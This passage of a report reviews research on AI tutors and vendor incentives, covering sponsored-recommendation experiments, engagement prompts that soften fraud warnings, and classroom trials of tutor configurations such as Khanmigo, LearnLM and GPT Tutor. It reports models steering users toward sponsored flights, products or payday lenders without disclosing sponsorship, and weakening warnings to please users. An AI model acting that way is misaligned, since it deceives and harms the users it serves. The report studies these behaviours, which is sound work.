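Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 28 percent. The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64 percent) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent). The same configuration can therefore affect users differently, and a test with only one kind of user could miss the worst behavior.

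In a second experiment, many models brought up the sponsored flight even though the customer had already chosen a cheaper airline. Their responses contained no false claims about either flight, but on average about 65 percent of them did not disclose the sponsorship.

When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended fewer sponsored flights. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more, often choosing them over 90 percent of the time. The researchers don't explain why. A vendor that tells a model to "put the student's learning first" should not assume that it will.

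In the experiment closest to a classroom, the system prompt encouraged a study assistant to promote the study products Chegg, Photomath or Brainly when this was necessary for the user's benefit. The user then asked for help with a math problem that the model could solve by itself. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., May 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The table shows how often some of the models in each study promoted a sponsored product.

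| Model | Study | Replies that promoted a study product (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Original | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Original | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 39 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Original | 47 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | Replication | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Replication | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Replication | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Replication | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Replication | 98 |
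| Gemma 3 27B | Replication | 100 |

The zeros may show only that GPT-5.1 followed the instruction literally, not that it was protecting the student, since a model that has just solved the problem has no need to send anyone to Chegg. GPT-5.1 was much less protective when a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the prompt promoted payday lenders. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders in that scenario, while every other model in the original study did so more than 60 percent of the time.

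Every model in the original study also tried to solve the math problem every time. Wu and colleagues counted this as a good result because no model withheld help to send customers to a sponsor. By the standards of tutoring, though, every model gave away the answer, so a model can do well in an experiment designed to detect disloyalty to customers without teaching a student anything.

The replication broadly confirmed the flight results. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time, and the two OpenAI models did so 53 percent of the time. The exact rates depend on which AI judge scores the replies. For the same replies from the open-weight models, the rates were 47, 65 and 71 percent with three judges.

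### An engagement prompt and fraud warnings

A tutor prompt written to increase usage is vaguer than advertising, which gives the model a product to promote, and asks mainly for warmth. An April 2026 study of investment advice, *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026), is closer to the tutor case. Powdthavee asked seven models about investments that included obvious frauds, such as a fund promising 40 percent a year with almost no ups and downs. No model endorsed a fraud when first asked, while about 13 to 14 percent of human volunteers did.

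The main experiment used no system prompt. In a follow-up with 1,920 runs, Powdthavee gave four of the models different system prompts. The engagement-oriented prompt described a friendly, supportive assistant that should help users feel good about their decisions, and it included the line "Match the energy and enthusiasm users bring to conversations."

Every reply still contained a warning, but the warnings got weaker. On a scale from 0 to 5, their strength fell by 0.44 points when the user was already keen to invest, and by 0.24 when the user asked neutrally. They remained strong, at 4.3 and 4.4. The effect was largest for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A prompt about protecting clients from harm produced the strongest warnings, so a deployer can also improve on the model's usual behavior.

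The follow-up covered only the first reply, so it may understate the problem. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini's warnings dropped by 2.33 points after the user pushed back once, even though no deployer had asked it to be encouraging. Powdthavee didn't test an engagement prompt and a persistent user together, though a tutor with such a prompt would face persistent users every day.

### What carries over to tutoring

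If a tutor responds as the financial advisers did, a usage prompt would seldom make it state falsehoods. It would still mention that $48 is wrong, but more softly and after more praise, and it would add offers the student hadn't asked for. A school checking the tutor's accuracy would find nothing wrong. This is a guess from related fields, because none of these experiments gave a tutor a usage prompt and measured what students learned.

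An AI tutor may well give in to a deployer's wishes more easily than an AI financial adviser. Developers train models not to help with fraud, and an impossible investment return is easy to recognize. A model has much less reason to resist when a deployer wants it to give quick answers, because students want them too and general-purpose models tend to give them anyway.

Some evidence suggests that system prompts can also improve tutoring. If a suggestion in a system prompt can change which flight a model recommends, a firm instruction to hold back answers should change how it teaches. The chatbots Neagu and colleagues studied provided more scaffolding when instructed to guide students, though often not much more. The strongest models in these experiments were about a year old by December 2026. Newer models may follow both good and bad instructions more closely, or they may be better at resisting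 bad ones.

The remedy that worked best for customers is unlikely to help many students. Maier and colleagues had users ask for a neutral table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one. This cut sponsored recommendations to 1 percent for the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. Part of that drop is to be expected, since the user had told the model to pick the cheapest flight. But telling the model to disregard instructions favoring sponsors also worked well, reducing the rates to 3.7 and 1.5 percent, respectively.

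A student could likewise type, "Don't tell me the answer, just help me find my mistake." But the student with the jacket problem may have less reason to ask for this than the traveler has to ask for the cheaper flight, because the student may have nine more problems to finish before dinner.

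## Randomized trials that compare configurations of an AI tutor

A system prompt can change what an AI tutor writes, but that matters to a school only if it changes what students can later do without the tutor. Researchers can measure this by giving similar students the same model in different configurations and then testing them without it. Other trials compare an AI product with ordinary lessons, written hints or a human tutor, so they provide less evidence about the effects of its configuration.

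Good trials of either kind are rare. A 2026 Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools found only 20 high-quality causal studies, according to *Launched*, a post by the British math platform Eedi.

### One model with two prompts

The closest test so far was a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025.

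About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's math. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced on their own and then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practice with books and notes only, with a plain chatbot called GPT Base, or with a more restricted one called GPT Tutor. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had the same interface.

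The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes both prompts for one of the problems. The GPT Base prompt, which a busy vendor could write in good faith, instructs GPT-4 to tutor the student through the problem and to "follow the student's instructions carefully."

The GPT Tutor prompt instructed GPT-4 to ask for the student's work before helping, reveal as little as possible at first and never give the full solution. It also contained the correct answer, the steps leading to it and teachers' notes on likely mistakes, such as thinking that the line 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 has a slope of 2, when the slope is 2/3. The prompt also described the student as learning about conditional propositions, which looks like a leftover from another lesson.

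The table gives estimated average scores out of 100, with the change from the books-only group in parentheses.

| Group | Practice, with any help allowed | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (about the same) |

The 17 percent fall is about 0.2 SD. Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be from 3 to 30 percent. GPT Tutor avoided nearly all of this harm, but it didn't improve on books and notes. Its true effect on the exam could plausibly be a gain or a loss of up to about 0.1 SD.

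The two chatbots used the same model, but students who had used GPT Tutor scored 5 points higher on the exam than students who had used the other chatbot, a difference of about 0.18 SD. The exam took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice and covered only what students had practiced, so the trial doesn't show whether the difference lasted.

GPT Base could have harmed students by giving them wrong answers or by giving them answers at all. Its users' most common message was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time.

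If GPT Base's wrong answers had misled students, students should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions it often got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no such pattern for logical errors and only weak signs of one for arithmetic errors. During practice, GPT Base's arithmetic errors also lowered students' marks about as much as its logical errors did, though arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch. The researchers concluded that most students were simply copying its answers.

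That helps explain why GPT Base did harm, but not which part of the GPT Tutor prompt prevented it. The prompts differed in at least two ways: GPT Tutor's told the model to withhold solutions, and it also supplied answers and teachers' notes. Separating the effects of these differences would take another group whose chatbot had the notes but still gave solutions on request. That comparison would help a vendor decide whether to pay teachers to write notes for thousands of problems.

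The trial also used an old model. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, so students who copied from it would earn much better practice scores. The trial can't show whether this would make the copying worse or whether clearer, more reliable explanations would teach some students more.

The result is still the best evidence that configuration can affect learning. But GPT Base was close to the ordinary ChatGPT available at the time and wasn't configured to make money, so the trial mainly shows the harm a vendor could do by keeping the default configuration.

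### Materials, problem order and rules for moving on

A deployer can also change what information a chatbot has about the course. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) tested this in lessons on Belgium's income tax with 2,440 secondary students in 58 Flemish schools. Students within each class were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first used the existing course materials. The second had condensed lessons and a chatbot with general information about taxation but not the details of the Belgian tax code. The third had a chatbot that included those details and adapted the lesson to the student's answers.

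Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte report that the tailored chatbot raised the share of students who completed the module by 9.7 percentage points, while the generic one lowered it by 5.0. They suggest that the tailored version increased students' confidence and the generic one reduced it. The generic chatbot would be cheaper for a vendor to sell across many countries.

The completion rates in the paper don't match those effects. They are 33.5 percent for the tailored chatbot, 23.8 percent for the generic one and 19.3 percent for the usual materials, which would mean even the generic chatbot helped. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte probably swapped the last two figures, since the gap between 33.5 and 23.8 is exactly 9.7 points and they describe the generic group's rate as the lowest. If so, the generic chatbot did make students less likely to finish, but the paper needs to be corrected before anyone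 relies on that finding.

The results for learning are weaker still. Only 617 students (25.3 percent) completed the test at the end of the module, so the researchers had to make assumptions about everyone else's scores. The reported average effect of offering the tailored chatbot is 0.06 SD in the abstract and 0.036 SD in the introduction.

They also estimate that it improved retention two months later by 0.36 SD among students who finished the module only because they had the tailored version. This calculation normally assumes that the chatbot helped only by getting more students to finish. If it also taught better than the usual materials, 0.36 SD overstates the effect of finishing.

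The choice of practice problems can matter even when the chatbot stays the same. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues report the five-month trial that Adak and colleagues described as encouraging. Students at ten Taipei high schools took a Python course from January to June 2025. They all had the same lessons and chatbot, which was prompted not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while software chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

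The software kept many competing guesses about each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling. After the student solved a problem, it gave more weight to the guesses that fitted the student's work, including the number of serious attempts and whether the student had asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and assigned the first problem from the sequence with the highest predicted performance. GPT-4o had drafted the problems, and teaching assistants had checked them.

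The students with personalized problems scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without devices. The plausible range is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

Chung and colleagues equate a gain of 0.15 SD with as much as six to nine months of schooling, because students in high-performing school systems typically learn about 0.2 to 0.3 SD in a year. The comparison is poor for a first programming course, where a beginner can become competent in a few months.

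The students were also unusually motivated. They had all volunteered, as The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, pointed out, and could earn a certificate to use in college applications. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 who took part, excluding students who dropped out or whom the researchers flagged for cheating, among others. Dropout rates were similar in the two groups, so the exclusions probably didn't create the difference between them. But students in a required seventh-grade class might respond quite differently.

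Another setting controls when a student may move on. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a "mastery" rule, along with AI help, on more than 6,000 middle school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. Their platform, NUMI, showed a short video and then set practice problems. The rule required students to answer three problems in a row correctly before moving on. Students without the rule could leave an exercise much sooner.

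The researchers separately randomized whether students had an AI tutor. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution after making a mistake, while students with it went through the solution interactively and could ask about particular steps. Students could also sometimes press a "Help me get started" button, which offered two possible first steps, one based on a common misconception.

All students had the same videos and problems, so NUMI isolates the effect of the AI, which *One Click Away* could not do for Khanmigo. Students practiced for one class period in March 2026 and took a four-question test about a week later, with two questions on a topic they had practiced and two on a topic other students had practiced.

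Among students without AI, those with the mastery rule completed 4.6 more problems in the first exercise, spent 6.7 more minutes on it, and were 28.7 percentage points more likely to get three problems right in a row. A week later, they did no better on the test than students without the rule. Some may have reached three in a row through lucky guesses or by getting used to one type of problem.

The AI slowed students down. In the first exercise, they completed about one problem fewer without the mastery rule and nearly three fewer with it. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get the next problem right.

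The AI made almost no difference to test scores without the mastery rule. When the rule was in place, students who used the AI were about 3 percentage points more likely to correctly answer the question based on the first exercise. The gain is small, but the practice itself had added only about 4 points on the same kind of question, so the AI may have nearly doubled what students retained from one class period.

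The evidence for that gain is borderline. The analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), is dated six days after testing ended. Its main comparison is between each student's practiced and unpracticed topics, and by that measure Oreopoulos and colleagues found no clear benefit across both exercises from combining AI with the mastery rule. The 3-point gain comes from a narrower comparison, which they preferred because nearly every student had reached the first exercise. That is a good reason, but the result needs to be replicated.

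### Products compared with hints, human tutors or ordinary lessons

In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi tested LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the seven-week trial. Students who got a multiple-choice question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person alone or LearnLM with a person checking each message before it was sent.

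| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second try (%) | Right on the first question of the next topic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4 | 56.2 |
| Human tutor | 91.2 | 60.7 |
| LearnLM with a human checking | 93.0 | 66.2 |

LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic attracted the most attention. The plausible range runs from a 1.4-point deficit to a 12.4-point lead, so the two may be equally good. LearnLM's 10-point lead over written hints is much more certain.

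The two columns also show how misleading an immediate measure can be. Compared with a hint, a human tutor raised success on the second try by about 26 points but success on the next topic by only 4.5. A vendor that reported success on the second try would make its tutor look several times more useful than it was for new material.

The human checkers sent 74 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in the whole set. Most of the problems concerned timing and tone. The checkers changed the pace in 44 percent of their edits, often because the model kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. A vendor trying to cut costs would have an obvious reason to remove the checkers. The product might then perform differently, and the trial can't show how that would affect students.

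Eedi began a larger trial in the spring of 2026, again with Google DeepMind. It has 1,525 students in ten British schools and lasts about a term. Two of its four groups get the same AI tutor with human checking, but in one of them the tutor also receives information about the student's past performance and misconceptions. Comparing these two groups tests the effect of the tutor's configuration. The trial's main outcome is the score on a standardized math test.

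Eedi promised results for the summer of 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December. The trial might also miss a modest benefit. Its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), lists a planned sample of 1,200 students and a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between those two groups. Another trial, planned for the 2026–27 school year with about 5,900 students, will measure Eedi's effect on math scores, according to J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*.

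The average effect was larger in the Sierra Leone trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode. Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned 24 of 48 math classes to use the mode in half their lessons for eight weeks, between October and December 2025. The other classes had ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the tests.

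Classes assigned to Guided Learning gained 0.258 SD more, with a plausible range from 0.027 to 0.488. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) described this as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The conversion gives such large numbers because students in the comparison countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. The bottom of the plausible range would convert to about two months.

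Students who were already good at math benefited more. The researchers estimate that a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while a student who started one SD below average gained about 0.06 SD. A school that bought Guided Learning to help its weakest students might therefore see little benefit. Of the 1,763 students who enrolled, 1,637 took the final test and 1,423 had results from both rounds, according to the AEA RCT Registry.

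Ghahramani also contrasted the trial, in which 69 percent of students reached the 12-hour target, with the 5 percent problem. But these students used Gemini in lessons their teachers had planned around it, so the comparison is weak evidence of the product's appeal.

In the logs, Guided Learning mostly behaved as Google intended. By Google's count, Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. Students sought a solution in 25 percent of their questions in the first week and 10 percent in the last.

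It is harder to say how much the mode itself contributed, because students also worked in pairs, and teachers wrote starting prompts and led a discussion at the end. *Teaching with Gemini* describes the whole package as an integrated approach in which the teachers' work is as essential as the AI. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. To isolate the mode's effect, the trial would have needed a third group that used ordinary Gemini in the same kind of lesson.

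### Which version a vendor would have kept

None of these trials randomized the vendor's incentive. In each trial, people who wanted students to learn designed at least one version of the tutor, and no one configured a version to win contract renewals.

| Trial | Length | Who paid for it or ran it | Who designed the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Four 90-minute sessions | Three research programs, mainly at the Wharton School | Researchers and teachers |
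| Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte | One module, with a test two months later | European Union | Researchers |
| Chung and colleagues | Five months | Wharton's Mack Institute, with the Taipei city government as a partner | Researchers |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues (NUMI) | One class period, with a test a week later | Smith Richardson Foundation, Canadian research councils and J-PAL | Researchers |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Seven weeks | Google and Eedi | Google and Eedi |
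| Eedi Labs (no results yet) | About one term | Learning Engineering Virtual Institute | Eedi and Google DeepMind |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Eight weeks | Google, with support from Google.org and the Gates Foundation | Google, with lessons by teachers |

This report identifies the funder of the Taipei trial from the Mack Institute's *Enabling Personalized Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, which lists a matching proposal, and the funder of Eedi's current trial from a company press release carried by AM 590 The Answer. Google and Eedi tested their own products, and evaluations by developers tend to report larger effects. University researchers ran the trials that vary the tutor's configuration most directly.

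To test the effect of incentives, researchers could have design teams configure the same model, paying some teams for how much students use the tutor and others for students' later test scores, and randomly assign classes to the resulting tutors. They would probably need dozens of teams, because a difference between two teams' results could just mean that one had better designers.

Even without such a trial, the existing results suggest that a vendor running the same experiments as A/B tests would keep different versions depending on which outcomes its dashboard measured.

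In the Turkey and Taipei trials, a vendor that judged versions by messages or minutes would have kept the better one. Students in Turkey sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem than they sent GPT Base, and spent 13 percent more time with it. In Taipei, students with personalized problems also spent more time and made more attempts, and Chung and colleagues think this explains nearly all of the students' gain. If the vendor charged a flat license fee, though, it might have preferred GPT Base, because students sent it fewer messages.

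The vendor would have made worse choices by counting completed problems. The two Taipei groups completed almost the same number, so it would have seen no reason to pay for personalized problems. In Tennessee, it would have kept the mastery rule and dropped the AI, giving up the only combination that showed any sign of helping students a week later. It could also have truthfully told schools that many more students were reaching "mastery."

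Asking students wouldn't have corrected these mistakes. Those who used GPT Base scored lower on the exam but didn't think they had learned less or done worse. Those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they would have otherwise, but they scored about the same as students who had only books and notes.

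## What happens when students avoid a tutor that withholds answers

A tutor can't teach students who don't use it. If a vendor configures a model to withhold answers and students ignore it, the vendor will have to justify an unused product when the contract comes up for renewal. The vendor could easily make the tutor more popular by letting it give more answers. Khan Academy has faced this problem with Khanmigo, and researchers have unusually detailed records of what students did.

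### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

The trial in *One Click Away* ran from 2024 to 2026 in Hamilton County, Tennessee. It covered students who were behind in math and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, usually in groups of four to eight. In each of 18 middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and math software.

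Students could open Khanmigo by clicking an icon beside the problem, or click a ready-made request such as "Help me check my answer." They had a teacher in the room and time set aside for practice. Those still in remedial classes averaged about 45 minutes a week on Khan Academy in the second year, but they opened Khanmigo fewer than three times a week.

Message records from the second year cover 563 students and about 100,000 exercise sessions. Of these students, 96 percent messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in 14 percent of exercise sessions and 17 percent of those that included a mistake. Between fall and spring, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes among students in the program, while chats stayed at about 2.6 a week.

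| What students sent | Share of messages (%) |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4 |
| A click on a ready-made request | 24.2 |
| A math question or a step of reasoning | 14.5 |
| Minimal replies, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6 |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3 |

A tutor that keeps asking short questions will get short replies, so the bare answers aren't necessarily a sign of laziness. Some students pressed for solutions. One, in an exchange the researchers paraphrased, wanted the answer because "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again." But such requests made up at most an eighth of the messages, so students mostly avoided the tutor by ignoring it rather than arguing with it.

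The trial can't show whether withholding answers deterred students, because no group had a version that gave answers. Students could also get help after a mistake without sending the tutor a message. Khan Academy's exercises include written step-by-step hints and worked examples, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Khan Academy staff.

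In the Turkish trial, students given GPT Tutor, which withheld answers, used it more than other students used a chatbot that gave answers. This is some reason to doubt that withholding answers drives students away, although Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have disengaged from GPT Tutor once they realized it wouldn't give them answers.

The average gain in Tennessee was about 0.06 SD a year, with a plausible range of about zero to 0.13 SD. Most of it probably came from practice. Each hour on Khan Academy raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of the platform without AI, which Oreopoulos and Low use as a benchmark, found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Among the Tennessee students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more, but chatting more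 made no difference once the researchers accounted for skills mastered.

These comparisons don't rule out a benefit from the tutor. The Tennessee figure is above the average without AI, and students who ask for help may be the ones struggling. But with so few conversations, the tutor had little chance to help.

### Khan Academy's redesign

Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* says that only around 15 percent of students with access to Khanmigo engaged with it, and Sal Khan told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students.

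North Carolina's budget for fiscal year 2027 includes $500,000 for Khanmigo, down from the $10 million that lawmakers originally recommended, according to *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026). Low use may not be the reason for the cut, since many states had become more cautious about AI in schools.

Khan Academy decided in January 2025 to rebuild the product, according to its *Built in the Open*. It tried the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts during the 2025–26 school year and released it to US teachers and districts in late June 2026. Meanwhile, on January 29, 2026, it set the tutor in the existing version to open automatically. This didn't noticeably change how often the Tennessee students messaged the tutor, so they probably hadn't just overlooked the icon.

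The redesigned Khanmigo also guides students through assignments and starts conversations itself, though Khan notes that students can still decline to engage. Students earn gems, which count toward class competitions and which they can spend on accessories for the Khanmigo character. Khan Academy has also brought back streaks, and the new ones are weekly, like those in the Peruvian trial.

Meyer's critical essay on the redesign, *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, relays a common doubt about why the tutor would have to push itself on students ever more aggressively if it were so valuable. The question is fair, since the product's benefits remain unproven. But students who need help are often bad at asking for it, and good teachers also go to students who are stuck without waiting to be asked.

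The gems and streaks are meant to raise usage, but they may also raise learning, because they reward practice, which seems to have produced the Tennessee gains. In the two-task model, the tasks would then help each other. Schools also want more usage. In *Built in the Open*, Mercy Acart, a high school's dean of data analytics, praises a dashboard that shows which teachers' classes use Khan Academy most, because Acart can then ask those teachers how they get 80 or 90 percent of their students to use it.

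Khan Academy judges changes to its tutor, Khanmigo, by more than usage. It runs A/B tests with two main measures. One is whether students who have used Khanmigo get the next problem in the exercise right without it. The other is an AI judge's rating of whether students reason with the tutor or just ask for answers. Conversation length is a secondary measure, and staff will accept slightly shorter conversations to improve a main measure. Giving away answers is also a secondary measure, so in principle they could accept a little more of that too.

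Udeshi and colleagues report that, over five months and more than 40 experiments, success on the next problem rose by 10 percent and the reasoning measure by 14 percent. Success on the next problem is a much better target than minutes of use, but it is weak evidence of what students will remember in a week. Some individual results are also uncertain. Khan Academy announced that giving the tutor information about a student's recent attempts raised success on the next problem by 3.4 percent, but the staff paper gives a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

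These measures also depend on which students use the tutor. Both improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, which Udeshi and colleagues attribute to the greater motivation of students who use the platform when no teacher requires it. A tutor that drove away reluctant students could therefore seem to be getting better.

### Whether Khanmigo became freer with answers

Khan Academy has partly relaxed its rule against giving answers, which *Built in the Open* says "needed more nuance." Before a student submits an answer, Khanmigo should encourage an attempt and offer gentle hints. After a wrong answer, it can be more direct and walk through the work.

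The tutor seems to have become stricter before submission. In three experiments shown in the table, it gave away far fewer final answers. Dashes mark measures with no statistically significant change.

| Change | Answers given away before submission | Length of conversations | Students reasoning with the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped a math-checking program from giving the tutor lengthy guidance | −85.5% | +7.7% | −18.1% |
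| Told the tutor how well the student had mastered the skill | −55.2% | +2.8% | — |
| Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 | −96.7% | +9.9% | — |

The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Khan Academy's blog reported a fall of 50 percent, not 85.5 percent, for what appears to be the change in the first row.

In that experiment, conversations got longer while students did less of the reasoning. Udeshi and colleagues think this happened because students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. A vendor that looked only at the length of conversations would have concluded that students were becoming more engaged.

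The improvement from each change also partly wore off because some students quickly found new ways to coax out answers. A tutor can therefore end up giving away answers even if the vendor never decided to loosen the rules.

So far there is no sign that Khan Academy made Khanmigo give away more answers to win students back. But Khan Academy's measure of this covers only the time before a student submits an answer. A student could type any number, get it wrong and then ask for the explanation. A full explanation at that point may be good teaching if the student has made a real attempt. No trial has yet shown whether the redesign as a whole raises test scores.

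### Resistance to hints

The problem extends beyond Khanmigo and beyond children. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson et al., 2026) analyzed 500 conversations between university students and AI tools. Of these, 400 came from four optional tools with teaching constraints, such as asking guiding questions. The other 100 came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their work.

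One of their measures scores how much students resist a tutor's hints and guiding questions:

resistance = (demands for the answer + ½ × hints ignored) ÷ hints offered

If a tutor offers ten hints, and the student demands the answer after two and ignores three others, the score is 0.35. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified students' replies, and its scores correlated fairly well (0.67) with the researchers' own ratings.

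The same biochemistry students used two of the tools at different points in a semester. One asked questions but gave answers when pressed, and it scored 0.16 for student resistance. The other kept asking guiding questions until students showed that they understood, and it scored 0.33. The stricter rule may have caused the extra resistance, but students also used that tool later in the semester, when they were probably more tired and short of time. They still went along with many of its hints.

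Students also put off using the optional tools. Nearly 60 percent of the stricter tool's use fell in a single exam week, and the tool with the most even use still had 41 percent in its busiest week. A student with an exam the next morning has little time for guiding questions. Students used the unrestricted assistant throughout the semester, probably because they had weekly assignments to do with it. But 92 percent of those conversations were mainly attempts to get answers, compared with 66.5 percent for the constrained tools. Building AI into a course may stop the rush before exams without making students more interested in explanations.

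Kobler and colleagues also checked whether satisfaction ratings differed between students who were exploring ideas and students who were seeking answers. In a separate collection of 100 conversations between ChatGPT and students learning to write in English, they found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.02). The sample was too small to rule out a weak relationship, and nobody measured what the students learned. Still, a vendor with only satisfaction ratings would have had trouble telling the two kinds of conversation apart.

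### Leaving for another chatbot

Students who dislike a tutor that withholds answers can often use something else. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a question-asking chatbot that an instructor built for about fifteen students in a computational course. The instructor reports that it worked very well for students who were willing to engage but was useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away."

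*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many students leave. The researchers randomly assigned students in an introductory Python course to one of four versions of a GPT-4o assistant. Two versions only asked guiding questions, and the other two gave brief explanations. In each pair, one version could see the problem and the student's code. None would write a complete solution.

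Of the 132 students in the analysis, 20 (15 percent) said they had also used another chatbot. The share was highest, at 7 of 30 (23 percent), for the version that only asked questions and could see the student's work. It was 9 to 15 percent for the other versions, but chance could easily explain the difference. The share of students who leave may be higher than these figures, because the researchers excluded anyone who never used the assigned assistant.

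Seventeen of the 20 said the assistant hadn't given them enough guidance, and one called it "super rigid." A supervisor in the British LearnLM trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* that frustrated students often "lost complete interest in the question."

Students may have had good reason to avoid a tutor that withholds answers. About half of those with a question-only assistant could fully explain a bug they had just fixed, compared with almost two thirds of those whose assistant gave explanations. This gap could also be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a strict tutor teaches well. The question-only version that couldn't see the student's work had the highest usage by one measure, with 11 messages per problem compared with four or five for the others, but some of its users complained of going in circles.

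The developers of general-purpose chatbots also offer tutoring modes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic made a learning mode available to all Claude users. Students turned these modes on themselves and could switch back to ordinary answers. Google also offered college students in several countries a free year of its paid AI plan, and both ChatGPT and Gemini had free versions that teenagers could use.

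A mode that students can switch off may help those who want to learn, but it does little to restrain someone who wants to finish a worksheet. Students' access to other chatbots limits what a vendor can achieve by being strict. It also gives the vendor an excuse to be lenient, since it can argue that students will otherwise get answers from ChatGPT. That argument is stronger for homework than for supervised sessions on laptops the school controls, and it doesn't explain most of what happened in Tennessee, where students kept practicing on Khan Academy but didn't talk to the tutor.

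### Supervised practice and human encouragement

Students also avoid AI programs that have no answers to withhold. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials of an AI platform on which elementary students read stories and got individual feedback. The trials took place in two US districts, with 174 and 181 students. Some students used the platform alone, while others had a human tutor who encouraged them and dealt with technical problems but didn't teach reading.

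Among the students working alone, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never used the platform, even though the schools had scheduled time for it. Those who used it tended to be higher achievers. The human tutors raised average weekly use by about 1 minute in the first district, from 2.2 minutes, and by 4.4 minutes in the second, from 5.2. Students with tutors also read 71 to 80 percent more stories, but their reading scores didn't improve.

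The trials don't rule out a benefit from more use, because the encouragement added only about 22 minutes of use in one district and 98 in the other over the whole program. If an hour of reading practice raised scores as much as an hour of math practice did in Tennessee, 98 extra minutes would raise them by about 0.01 SD, which is far too little for such small trials to detect.

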